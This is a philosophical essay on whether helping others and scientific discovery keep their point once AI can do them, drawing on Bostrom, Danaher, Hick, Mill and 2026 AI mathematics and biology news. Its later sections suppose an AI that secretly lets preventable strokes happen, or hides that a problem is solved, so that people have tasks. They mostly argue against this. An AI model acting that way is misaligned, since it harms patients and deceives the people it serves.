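# Whether helping others and scientific discovery keep their point when an AI can do them or arrange them

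## The question and the ideas it depends on

Practical benevolence means acting to relieve or prevent other people's needs, rather than just wishing them well. Discovery means finding out something that nobody, or nobody in one's community, knew before. Both normally respond to something outside the person doing them, such as a patient's pain or an unsettled conjecture. If an AI could meet every serious need and settle every question that has an answer, neither would require human effort. One response is to keep some dangers or open problems so that human effort still matters. Critics reply with what can be called the self-defeat argument. Benevolence aims to end need and inquiry aims to end ignorance, so preserving need or ignorance for the sake of the helper or the inquirer frustrates the aim that made the work worthwhile.

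A nurse on a stroke ward turns her patients, watches for signs of a second stroke, and sits with the frightened ones at night. No machine exists that can do all of this better, catching a second stroke an hour sooner, never dropping anyone, and comforting patients more than she does. If one did, a nurse who insisted on doing the work herself would be giving her patients worse care than the machine could, and the concern for them that brought her into nursing would be a reason to let it take over.

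The mathematician's case takes less imagining. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that he steered the model, that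 it outpaced him near the end, and that he does not yet understand all of the mathematics in the proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him writing of "a loss of a principal guiding light", along with his much more hopeful view of what comes next. Alpöge took part in the discovery, but a number theorist elsewhere who had worked on the hypothesis for twenty years would only have read about it in the news. Suppose she could also have any other open problem in her field solved overnight by asking.

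### How far the premise holds in late 2026

She cannot quite do that yet, and the nurse is even further from running out of work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so on a crude count fewer than one in ten led to something it thought worth publishing. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, by the count in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so people have to check the rest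 by reading. In biology the argument is partly over credit. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, and a researcher in Copenhagen answered that his group already knew of it. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people go hungry, and almost everywhere people still do the work of lifting, washing and feeding the sick.

The enzyme dispute shows the difference between discovery and priority, which means being the first to find something out. Anthropic says that 950 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, and that one of them picked out a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The company's researchers have not worked out what the sequences do, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery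 is sparking controversy* reports that no peer-reviewed journal has published the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had also shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and he fears that Anthropic trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company used his work. If Mestre's dates and Anthropic's denial are both right, his group has priority, but Claude still found something that most biologists did not know. The same discovery can therefore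 happen twice, which leaves some room for people to find things out after an AI has.

### Doing the task, holding back, setting it up

In the simplest case, the AI does the task itself. The patients recover, and the AI proves the theorem. If this is bad for anyone, it is bad for the nurse and the mathematician, who have lost an occupation.

Things change if the AI could do the task but holds back. The patient still needs care and the nurse's work meets that need, but only because the AI, which would do the work better, isn't doing it. The patient is worse off, because it takes an extra hour for anyone to notice the second stroke. With a theorem the harm is harder to identify, though there may still be some. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depend on the generalised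 version of Riemann's hypothesis. If an AI that could prove it held back, everyone working in those areas would have to keep treating those results as conditional.

Holding back can also have ordinary motives. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of modern physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the committee first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. Nobody was saving the problem for human beings, but a mathematician who kept working on it that autumn was in much the same position as if they had been, because she was looking for a proof that might already exist.

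The AI might also set the task up from the start, by composing a puzzle whose answer it already has or, much worse, by making people ill so that the nurse has someone to look after. An *arranged task* is a need or puzzle that an AI or another person has created, or left in place, so that someone can deal with it. The composed puzzle is an arranged task, and so is a stroke that an AI could have prevented but allowed for the nurse's benefit. The Yang–Mills delay is not one, because the committee had a different reason for it.

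What the person knows also matters. A mathematician who knows that the AI has the answer, but wants to work it out anyway, is doing something close to solving a crossword. If the AI has let her believe that the problem is still open, she has been deceived about what her years of work are for.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if the development of AI went well. In a review with the same title, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains the distinction on which most of the book depends. One side of it is *shallow redundancy*, the condition of people whose paid work the economy no longer needs. A nurse in this condition has lost her job, but she still has enough to live on if the wealth has been shared out. She can still visit a sick neighbour or teach her son to read, and a mathematician can still study prime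 numbers. Bostrom regards this as a relatively superficial problem. His answer is a leisure culture, meaning an upbringing and customs that prepare people for friendship, art, sport and hobbies instead of employment.

*Deep redundancy* also removes the point of almost every kind of effort, including most of what people would do with their leisure. Hammerton gives two of Bostrom's examples: exercise becomes unnecessary when tiny machines can condition the body during sleep, and study becomes unnecessary when an AI can edit new skills straight into the brain. Helping others loses its point in the same way. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom observed that people now need one another for conversation and support, and that better artificial companions would remove one way they can be useful to each other. He compared practical necessities to an insect's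 exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape, and wondered what would become of people without those necessities.

Bostrom calls such a world *post-instrumental*, meaning that it does not need human effort for any practical result. This requires more than AI being better than people at everything. If nursing machines were better than human nurses but few and expensive, most patients would still need a human nurse. Human effort becomes redundant only when the better help is also cheap and plentiful. Even then, Bostrom allows for some exceptions, though he expects close to full unemployment if AI succeeds.

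Some people would still want things they couldn't have. Two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht in the world, however rich the world gets. But neither could get a longer one by working harder, which is what matters here.

This is also why older utopias are of limited help. Nurses would still have plenty to do in most of them because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises Bostrom's complaint, people still fall ill and die, though everyone has good free health care.

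### Final, instrumental and ameliorative value

How much anyone loses in such a world depends on what made activities like nursing and proving theorems valuable. A thing has *instrumental value* for what it brings about, which is the only value a bandage has. It has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, as an evening with an old friend is, whatever else comes of it. Most of what people do has some of each, and the proportions are easy to misjudge. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another review of Bostrom's book, highlights his finding that many supposedly intrinsic goods have a large instrumental part and lose their appeal once a person's presence no longer helps. In its example, if a child would be better off with an artificial nanny that is emotionally responsive and even flawed in the right ways, a parent who takes over may be indulging himself at the child's expense.

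The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya uses the term *ameliorative value* for the value of meeting a need or solving a problem that it would be better not to have. Putting out a fire and treating a stroke both have it. He contrasts it with the value of activities that would be worth doing even in a life without problems, which plausibly include listening to music. Someone whose aims are all ameliorative has little to look forward to in achieving them. One of Setiya's cases is John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and reformer. As a young man, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression.

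Ameliorative value need not be instrumental. Suppose the nurse cares about tending the sick for its own sake, as a way of loving them, and would care about it even if it made no difference to the outcome. Her tending then has final value. But it still depends on somebody being sick, and no decent nurse would wish for another stroke so that she could do more tending. So even if helping is good in itself, it doesn't follow that a world with nobody to help lacks anything it ought to have.

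Mathematics is harder to classify. If not knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a defect, roughly as an illness is, then proving it is ameliorative work, and the sooner anyone finishes it the better. But working on it could instead be like music, something a trouble-free life would still contain. In that case, an AI that provides the answer may take something away as well as give something. Much of the disagreement about discovery is over which of these views is right.

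It also makes some difference whether an activity has a built-in endpoint. Setiya calls activities without one atelic, and his example in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* is hanging out with friends, which nobody could complete. Proving a theorem ends with the proof, while thinking about numbers has no endpoint. But thinking about numbers may become a rather different activity if an AI answers every question as soon as it is asked.

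### What a pessimist might be claiming

People who find the post-instrumental world bleak make different claims about it. The most modest is that some value would be lost. Nobody would again help a stranger through a bad night when no one else could have, or be the first to see why a theorem is true. An optimist can accept this, and Bostrom more or less does. He told Clearer Thinking that such a life might require people to give up or rethink some of their values.

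The claim that life would be worse on balance is much larger, since it requires weighing the loss against everything gained, including an end to strokes. Bostrom thinks that getting rid of the miseries of human and animal life might be reason enough to want such a world, even before counting the pleasure and beauty it could contain. Hammerton objects that suggesting these goods make up for a shortage of meaning doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. That seems right, but the objection applies equally to a pessimist who is sure that the balance is negative.

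The most drastic claim is that life would have no point at all. Whether that is true depends largely on what gives a life meaning. According to Hammerton, Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that nobody meets that condition if human effort is entirely redundant, but he asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, which people in his utopia would have better opportunities to do than anyone has now.

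It is easy to mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for another. The number theorist's grief over her problem is good evidence that something has been lost. It is weak evidence that her life is now worse overall, and even weaker evidence that her life is pointless. She may well be glad to know that the hypothesis is true. Her grief is also not enough to justify keeping real needs in existence. Anyone who wants to do that must also explain to the people who have those needs, such as the patient on the stroke ward, why they should go on having them.

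## The view that something important would be lost

At fifteen John Stuart Mill read Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and decided to become a reformer of the world. He thought this also took care of his own happiness, because there would always be some progress to enjoy and the work was too large for anyone to finish. According to chapter V of his *Autobiography*, he was twenty and in low spirits in the autumn of 1826 when he asked himself the question that Setiya takes up, whether he would be happy if all his reforms came about at once. His answer was no. He explains that he had cared about the work for the sake of its goal, and when the goal lost its appeal, so did the work, and he got through the winter out of habit.

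When Mill imagined all his aims achieved, he felt he had nothing left to live for. In a post-instrumental world, the nurse and the mathematician would see their aims actually achieved, and a pessimist expects them to feel the same way.

That may be too quick. Mill had real work to do, since England in the 1820s still needed plenty of reform, but this didn't protect him. He blamed his education, which had trained him to take ideas apart and had done very little for his feelings. A reformer with more feeling for the people he was trying to help might have answered yes.

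A later passage in the chapter is harder to dismiss. Mill wondered whether the pleasures of life would stop being pleasures if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, with no struggle or hardship to sustain them. He felt that his dejection would continue until he had an answer. He found one in 1828 in Wordsworth's poems about the countryside and the feelings it arouses. The poems gave him pleasures that did not depend on struggle, that everyone could share, and that would remain after the great evils had gone, which left him optimistic, at least about happiness.

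### Danaher's argument from contribution

John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, had a different worry in 2017. People might be perfectly content in a world of advanced machines and still have nothing worthwhile left to do. Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, summarises his argument in detail, and Danaher wrote a shorter version himself for IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

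1. A life is meaningful partly because the person living it brings about, or helps to bring about, something objectively good, true or beautiful.
2. Machines capable enough to end the need for paid work would also be better than people at most of the work of relieving suffering and finding things out.
3. Once machines do that work, what people do no longer affects whether anyone relieves the suffering or finds out the truth.
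4. So people lose the meaning they got from contributing to the good and the true, and keep at most the meaning they get from making beautiful things and from play.

Danaher thought that such a life "certainly looks like a more impoverished form of existence".

Danaher started from objective value because he doesn't think that Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill for ever, would have a meaningful life even if he came to enjoy it. If meaning were only a matter of satisfaction, the main danger would be listless boredom, and in 2017 Danaher thought that social networks and apps that turn everyday activities into games might deal with that.

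People most often overlook the second premise. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher (2019) calls it naive to imagine that machines will take over the drudgery and leave people free for research or charity, because nobody is likely to have that much control over which activities get automated. He describes a paradox in which the automation that could free people from their jobs may also spoil what they hoped to do with their freedom. It could do so without replacing them completely, by helping so much that success comes too easily.

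Danaher treated beauty as a partial exception because it was less clear to him that machines would produce better art. This now looks like the weakest part of the argument, and if the exception fails, the pessimist's case gets stronger. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, supposes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that machines will eventually outdo people in almost every aesthetic quality anyone cares about. He has suffered from what he calls fits of dread about automation since ChatGPT came out.

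Danaher later put the argument more broadly, as the *severance problem*: people cannot flourish or live meaningfully without some significant connection between what they do and what happens to them and the world, and automating technologies cut that connection. Tigard (2021) quotes this version in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*. He thinks this already happens on a small scale, when people no longer need to find their own way around a city or remember a friend's birthday. He adds that machines make it worse when they can't explain what they do, and he would like designers to build assistants that recognise and answer demands for an explanation.

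Such an assistant might help the mathematician a good deal, because she could recover some of what she lost by questioning the AI about its proof until she understood every step. It would help the nurse much less, because she still wouldn't be the one who turned the patient at four in the morning, however well the machine explained why it had turned him.

Hauskeller objects that few people ever help to solve humanity's most pressing problems, and that it would be odd to conclude that everyone else's life is meaningless. A pessimist can reply that smaller contributions also give life meaning. A nurse who has never cured a disease may have helped hundreds of people through serious illness, and in a post-instrumental world that contribution would also disappear.

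Hauskeller's other objection is that rich people who have never had to work don't seem to find life any less meaningful than everyone else, and that most people get used to retirement. This is decent evidence about losing a job but not much evidence about deep redundancy, because the rich and the retired live in a world where many people still need help, and a retired nurse, for example, can volunteer at a hospice.

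Danaher did not intend the argument as a reason to despair. In 2017 he proposed that people merge with machines, through brain implants and similar devices, so that they could keep contributing. By 2019 he had lost enthusiasm for this idea, because the technology might not arrive in time, or at all, and if it did, it might return people to the working world that he thinks they should be glad to leave.

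He also observed, in his essay for IEET, that pursuing the good and the true makes most sense in an imperfect world, where people suffer and don't know things. This is Setiya's point about ameliorative value again, and it is a bigger problem for the pessimist than anything in Hauskeller. It means the pessimist has to show that contributing is good for the contributor, beyond the good it does for anyone else.

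### What an achievement requires

The most careful attempt to show this relies on the idea of achievement. Danaher takes it from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who defines an achievement as "a difficult process which culminates competently in a product" (quoted by Tigard). Danaher reads "product" loosely enough to include a finished marathon. With Sven Nyholm, another philosopher of technology, he later stressed that the result must also come from the agent's own contribution and not from luck. A woman who buys the winning lottery ticket hasn't achieved her fortune, even though she had to buy the ticket to win.

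Danaher and Nyholm think the value of the result matters too, but it doesn't have to be positive. Winning at Go can be an achievement even though it leaves the world neither better nor worse. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes the "gaps" that concern them, which appear when automation leaves workers without a crucial part in producing anything valuable. Danaher and Nyholm were writing about workplaces, but their conditions are easy enough to apply to an AI that does a task, holds back from it, or sets it up.

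When the AI does the task, the nurse may be as skilled as ever, but she has no part in the patient's recovery. Giving her a small part doesn't restore very much. If the machine decides when to turn each patient and tells her through an earpiece, she is contributing again, but she no longer uses the judgement that made nursing difficult and took her years to learn. The mathematician is somewhat better off, because she can ignore the AI's proof and work one out for herself. That would be hard, take skill and be entirely her own work. She would gain her own understanding of the theorem, which is worth having, though the rest of the world would gain nothing from it.

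When the AI holds back, the nurse needs all her skill to notice the patient's second stroke. But Danaher and Nyholm give no credit for burdens that someone has added arbitrarily, just as running a marathon is no greater an achievement if the runner ties her shoelaces together. The stroke is hard to catch only because a much better way of catching it is going unused. The nurse's contribution is also doubtful. If the AI would step in the moment she failed, the patient never really depended on her. If it would let him die, he did depend on her, but someone has put his life at risk so that she could save it.

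When the AI sets up the task, the result is less valuable. A puzzle it composes can be as hard as any open problem and take as much skill, and the person who solves it can fairly say that she did it. But the AI already had the answer, so her success is closer to a win at Go than to a discovery. It is worse if the AI invents an illness for a nurse to treat. The patient recovers because of the nurse and has every reason to thank her, but together the AI and the nurse have only put him back where he started, after making him suffer.

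So Danaher and Nyholm can explain why none of the three situations gives people quite what they have now, but they can't show from this that people would achieve less overall. Someone who can no longer achieve anything at work might achieve more elsewhere, in a sport or in bringing up her children, and Danaher and Nyholm suggest looking outside the workplace.

Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost to Google's program in 2016 and later retired, doesn't fit their account very well. After the match he could still beat almost any human through his own skill and effort. He was upset, in the words Lederman quotes, that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had lost his rank, and with it his reason for playing, but every condition for achievement was still in place. A nurse who never thought of herself as the best in the world wouldn't suffer this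 kind of loss.

### Whether loving the good is enough

Danaher borrowed the good, the true and the beautiful from Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher of meaning whose theory Bostrom also discusses. In the version Danaher gave for IEET, people's lives gain meaning as they act for the moral good, try to reach a true picture of reality, and produce or admire things of great beauty. Admiring is a surprising item on that list, because people can admire a cathedral they didn't help build. If admiring beauty can give life meaning, a pessimist needs to explain why following an AI's proof, or being glad that nobody has strokes any more, couldn't do so too.

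Bostrom makes roughly this point when he asks why people who can't meet Metz's requirement to produce value couldn't make do with loving and appreciating the good. He then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Hammerton reports that it combines elements of earlier theories and that people can satisfy it without producing anything good, but he complains that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom's account therefore shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, and a pessimist can prefer another.

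Hauskeller argues for the same conclusion without a theory. Writing a wonderful book may make the writer's life more meaningful, but reading it may do the same for other people. People find meaning in walking through landscapes that nobody designed, and he sees no reason why they couldn't also find it in what machines have made.

Suppose two women live near the same hospital. One has nursed there for thirty years. The other has never been inside, but she is overjoyed whenever she hears that a patient has gone home. She may love the patients' recovery even more than the nurse, who is often too tired to think about it. Most people would probably still say that the nurse's life has more meaning, which supports Metz's view.

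Part of the reason, however, may be that the neighbour could have helped and didn't. Delight in other people's recovery seems a little shallow in someone who leaves all the work to others. This complaint doesn't apply if her help would have been useless, but some difference between the two women probably remains. The nurse's life is connected to what happened to those patients in a way that the neighbour's isn't, and appreciating a good thing, however sincerely, doesn't create that connection. Bostrom's reply makes the loss smaller but probably doesn't remove it.

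### Being needed by other people

The arguments so far concern a loss to one person, who used to produce a good result and no longer does. The young Karl Marx was more interested in the relationship between the person who produces something and the person who needs it. In notebooks from 1844, partly in comments on James Mill's book on political economy, he imagined people producing for one another as human beings and not for gain.

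Suppose that a baker makes bread in this spirit and a neighbour eats it. The baker sees that he has met a real need and sees his own abilities expressed in the bread. The neighbour learns that someone treated his hunger as a reason to work. Each can then recognise the other as someone like himself, with needs and the ability to meet them. According to Lederman, Marx thought that people become fully conscious of themselves through this recognition, and that human nature develops fully only in this way. On this view, nobody could become fully human if work were no longer needed.

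Few pessimists have claimed that much. The argument is awkward to use in defence of existing jobs, since Marx was contrasting this kind of production with what he saw around him, where people make things to sell and treat one another's needs mainly as a source of income. If he was right, most workers have little of this recognition to lose. It's also unclear how serious the need has to be. A friend who could have any cake in the world may still be touched that someone baked one for her. If baking her a cake can express the same recognition as making bread for someone hungry, people could go on recognising one another long after anyone goes hungry.

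Rousse makes a related case in *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who started from everyday skilled work. Even a carpenter alone in a workshop is dealing with other people, because the hammer is for driving nails, the nails are for a shelf, and the shelf is for whoever will use it. Rousse believes that people come to understand the world by trying to do things in it, failing, and having to answer to others for the result, and that without work they would become isolated spectators.

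Danaher draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that jobs keep people away from their families and friends, and that living without work looks selfish only while other people need one's contribution. He begins with the *hikikomori*, about half a million young people in Japan who have withdrawn into their homes. Some commentators think the pressure of school and work drove them indoors. They could illustrate Rousse's warning, but because they withdrew from a very demanding society, they are a poor guide to what people would do if society demanded nothing of them.

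The Czech playwright Karel Čapek dramatised this disagreement in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the modern use of the word "robot". Domin, who manages the robot factory, promises that within ten years robots will produce so much of everything that poverty and degrading labour will end. Alquist, the company's engineer, answers that there was something good in service and some kind of virtue in toil and weariness.

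Alquist groups service with toil and weariness, but they are worth considering separately. Toil and weariness are hard to defend by themselves. If a hoist can lift a patient as gently as two nurses can, using it only spares the nurses back pain. Lederman thinks that working to meet other people's significant needs makes the worker's own life go better, whatever the job, and that this is good in itself. He doesn't think the same of being the first to discover something. If he is right about service, Alquist has identified a real loss, even if every nurse would be happy to stop.

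### Looking for meaning outside work

The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther accept that a world without work would have an achievement gap, and they add a *striving gap*. They argue that people couldn't find meaning just in sincerely trying to do good, because people can only rationally try to do what they have some chance of doing. After enough trips up the hill, Sisyphus can't reasonably intend to leave the rock at the top. Similarly, a nurse can't reasonably set out to save a patient whom a machine has already saved.

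Even so, they are cautiously optimistic about life after work. They expect nursing, childcare, therapy and teaching to remain human professions, and they think a society made rich by automation could afford to expand them, so that everyone who wanted to could train for a part-time job helping people. Knell and Rüther think people could pursue the true and the beautiful by understanding what others have made. They don't want everybody to become a researcher, because nobody would be able to keep up with the results. But following a difficult theory or really taking in a symphony takes effort, and they think philosophers have undervalued this kind of understanding, partly because of a Protestant habit of prizing activity.

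Knell and Rüther's reply depends heavily on the helping professions staying human, which they admit is an assumption. They base it on the claim that AI systems cannot be conscious and therefore cannot have genuine empathy, and they acknowledge that this is a substantial claim in the philosophy of mind that needs more defence. Even if the claim is true, it might not be enough to support their reply, because a machine without feelings could still notice that a patient is frightened and know exactly what to say. If he only wants to stop being frightened, the machine is enough. A nurse can give him something an unconscious machine can't if he wants someone who cares whether he lives, but in that case she was never fully redundant. Their reply therefore works better as a response to the loss of paid jobs than to a post-instrumental world.

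Scripter is suspicious of any appeal to other sources of meaning. What gives a person's life meaning usually develops over many years, along with her sense of who she is and a social world in which her work matters. A number theorist of fifty may agree that gardening is a fine way to spend her time and still be unable to find in it the meaning that number theory gave her. Scripter concludes that some losses of meaning cannot be made up, even when there are many alternatives and some are better.

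He limits this to the coming decades of transition, when many people will have lost their work while others still have theirs. The limit is important because people born later would form their attachments in the new world, and might miss number theory as little as most people now miss hunting. Lederman likewise thinks that his children's generation will know how to live, though he fears that he won't be able to adapt himself.

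### How far the pessimist gets

Lederman says everyone should accept the pessimist's most modest claim, that some value would be lost, and it is hard to disagree. Danaher and Nyholm have identified something the nurse has now but wouldn't have once an AI could do or arrange the helping, and neither Bostrom nor Knell and Rüther have found a complete substitute for it. The case that something would be lost is stronger for helping than for discovery, because a person can still come to understand what an AI found first.

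None of this shows that life would be worse on balance. Danaher's 2017 argument concerns one source of meaning, and meaning is only one of the things that make a life good. Lederman, despite his dread, thinks that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the end of work. Life could also be better overall even with the losses that Scripter says cannot be made up. A widow, for example, may never find anyone who makes up for her husband and still say that she is living better at seventy than she did at forty.

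A pessimist who claims that life would have no point at all needs a premise about what every meaningful life must contain. Marx's theory of human nature would provide one, for anyone who accepts it. The severance problem would also provide one, because in that version of his argument Danaher says a meaningful life requires a significant connection between what people do and what happens. In 2017 he had treated contributing as something that adds to a meaningful life. But even if such a connection is required, life would lose its point only if automation cut every significant connection, including the ones between people who know each other. In the future that Danaher describes, people still have families and friends, and how they treat one another still affects how their lives go.

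## Whether need should be preserved so that people can help

If the nurse loses something real once nobody needs her, one way to preserve it would be to let some strokes happen. Almost no one defends that proposal when it is put so bluntly, but philosophers of religion have long defended something close to it in God's case, since on the usual view God could prevent every stroke and doesn't. They have worked on the problem much harder than anyone writing about machines, so this section starts with their case.

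### The case from theology

John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, gave the best-known version in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He borrowed the poet John Keats's idea that the world is a place where souls are made. Hick argued that if God had only wanted contented creatures, the world would be badly made, like an uncomfortable cage for a pet. He thought God wanted people to become good through their own choices, and that goodness acquired this way was worth more than goodness God had supplied ready-made.

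Hick imagined a world without suffering to show what suffering contributes. In that world, a murderer's knife turns to paper, and a child who falls from a height floats to the ground. Nobody can injure anyone, and because no one is ever in trouble, nobody can do anyone much good. Courage and kindness would have no use there, and Hick doubted that people could develop them. He granted that this world would be very pleasant, but thought it might be the worst of all possible worlds for making people good. Apart from the miracles, a world in which an AI prevents every stroke would be fairly similar.

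Richard Swinburne, who taught philosophy of religion at Oxford, argued in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998) that it is good for people to be of use to others, even when it harms them greatly and they never chose it. One of his examples is a man whose death in a railway accident leads the railway to install better signals. Relatives in such cases often say that at least the man did not die in vain, and Swinburne thinks they are right to find something good in that. On this view, a nurse is fortunate to have patients to care for, and it is also a little good for the patients that their illness gives her the chance to be kind.

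The relatives' consolation is real, but it comes after the crash, and none of them would have wanted the railway to cause one deliberately. If the railway could have installed the signals without a crash, the man did die in vain. In the same way, a stroke that an AI could easily have prevented is suffered in vain.

Hick also saw that some suffering has to look random and pointless if it is to move people to help. If every patient plainly deserved his stroke, or plainly benefited from it, nobody would feel much pity or rush to help. An AI that allowed suffering for this purpose would therefore have to hide what it was doing. A nurse who found out that it had allowed a stroke for the sake of her character would still look after the patient, but she would probably be furious, and she would tell it to stop.

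Other parts of the case depend on rights and powers that only God would have. Swinburne thought that God may allow people to suffer for one another's benefit because he gave them their lives, which gives him rights over them that no hospital or AI would have. Hick relied on a life after death in which everyone finally becomes good and nobody's suffering turns out to have been wasted. An AI that let a patient die for the nurse's sake could not give him such a life afterwards. Both men also believed in heaven, where nobody is ill, so even they thought of need as a temporary part of people's development.

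Philosophers and theologians who argue that God allows suffering so that people can help each other are explaining suffering that already exists. For that purpose, it may be enough to show that God could have had a good reason to allow it. Someone who wanted an AI running a hospital to let preventable strokes happen for the same reason would have to justify that decision in advance to the people who were going to have them.

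Hick doubted whether people would become kind at all if they grew up with nobody to help. That doubt is still serious despite these differences, but it is about how much need a child has to come across, and becoming kind may require far less need than strokes cause.

### How the self-defeat argument works

The self-defeat argument begins from what the nurse herself is trying to do:

1. Benevolence aims at the end of a need. The nurse turns her patient so that he will recover, and her work gets much of its value from serving that aim.
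2. Anyone who keeps him ill so that she can go on nursing ranks her role above his recovery.
3. The nursing that follows therefore no longer serves the aim that gave it value, and whoever kept him ill has spoiled the thing he meant to preserve.

Aristotle reasons the same way about war in book X, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that people fight to live in peace, and that a man who made enemies of his friends to have battles would seem utterly bloodthirsty. Such a man might fight bravely, but people admire courage in battle because the soldier is defending something, and this man gave up his friends to get the battle.

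Aristotle ranked the soldier's and the politician's lives below the philosopher's because war and politics aim at something beyond themselves. He was not worried that brave men would run out of wars. In the next chapter he says it would be absurd to picture the gods being brave or generous, since they face no dangers and have nobody to give money to, yet everyone supposes that they are the happiest of all beings. He did notice in the *Politics* that generosity can lose its opportunities. He complains that if people held all property in common, as Plato had proposed, nobody could do a kindness with his own property. But the kindnesses he mentions go to friends, guests and companions, who need not be poor.

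William Blake attacked people who had grown comfortable with the connection between pity and poverty. "The Human Abstract", from his *Songs of Experience* (1794), opens with a voice explaining that "Pity would be no more / If we did not make somebody Poor". In an earlier draft, a devil says only that mercy would end if nobody were poor, which is more or less true, in the way that there would be no firefighters without fires. In the published poem, Blake added the word "make", so that the same "we" who pity the poor also produce them. In the rest of the poem, this kind of virtue grows into a tree that bears deceit, and the ending places that tree in the human brain.

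Some philosophers would say that an AI that let a stroke happen had not made anyone ill. The distinction between causing harm and allowing it often matters, such as when preventing the harm would be difficult or dangerous. But it is hard to see why it would matter when the AI could easily and safely prevent the stroke and deliberately allows it so that someone will be ill.

In Egan's (1999) science fiction story *Border Guards*, people have replaced their brains with an almost indestructible device, and nobody can torture or kill them. They spend their time on mathematics, friendship and a kind of football played with a quantum wave. Margit, who is 7,594 years old, is one of the few who remember death, and she helped to build this world with her friend Grace. They used to laugh at people they called "the tragedians", who complained that the new age would have no martyrs or saints. Margit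 accepts that there will never be another Gandhi and that this is a loss of a kind. But she asks whether any great leader would have condemned humanity to endless misery to provide a backdrop for heroes. She decides that some of them would have, but that the downtrodden "had better things to do". She also thinks that working for a cause can only be noble if it is noble to succeed.

Egan complicates Margit's position with the case of Grace. Once the two women had won, Grace found everything that was left trivial, and she killed herself. Getting what she wanted left her unhappy, as John Stuart Mill feared it would leave him. The pessimist can fairly point to her. But bringing back torture, which she had survived and had devoted her life to ending, would have been a strange way to treat her despair. Margit thinks Grace should have lived long enough to find out that the world had not turned to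 ash.

Grace at least cared about the people she was saving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, is more suspicious of people who want a cause because it would do them good. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) compares them to someone choosing curtains to brighten a living room. He argues that a cause meant to improve the helper's mood doesn't have to help anyone, as long as the helper believes it does, which gives the helper a reason not to check too carefully. Yudkowsky thinks a real purpose starts when somebody notices that something terrible is happening to other people and tries to work out how to stop it. He would sooner step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself occupied if altruists ran out of people to help. He accepts that losing a purpose makes people unhappy, but not nearly as unhappy as a mother watching her child die.

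Lederman is harsher, suggesting that no narcissism is stranger than lamenting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. He attributes much of this lamenting to misplaced machismo. This is a little surprising from someone who thinks that service is good in itself and dreads its disappearance. But he also points out that people can grieve for something while knowing that its loss is good on balance. The charge of narcissism should therefore not be aimed at grief. A nurse who is glad that strokes have ended can miss her ward without being a narcissist, though she would start to look like one if she wanted the strokes back.

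### When the helper and the arranger are different people

The third step of the self-defeat argument works well when one person both keeps the patient ill and nurses him, or when a whole country's nurses vote to keep strokes going. But suppose the AI decides on its own to keep strokes going and tells nobody. The nurse still wants her patient to recover and does all she can to make that happen. The AI has not been benevolent to the patient, but that may not have been its aim. If it was designed to make nurses good, it would not be defeating its own purpose.

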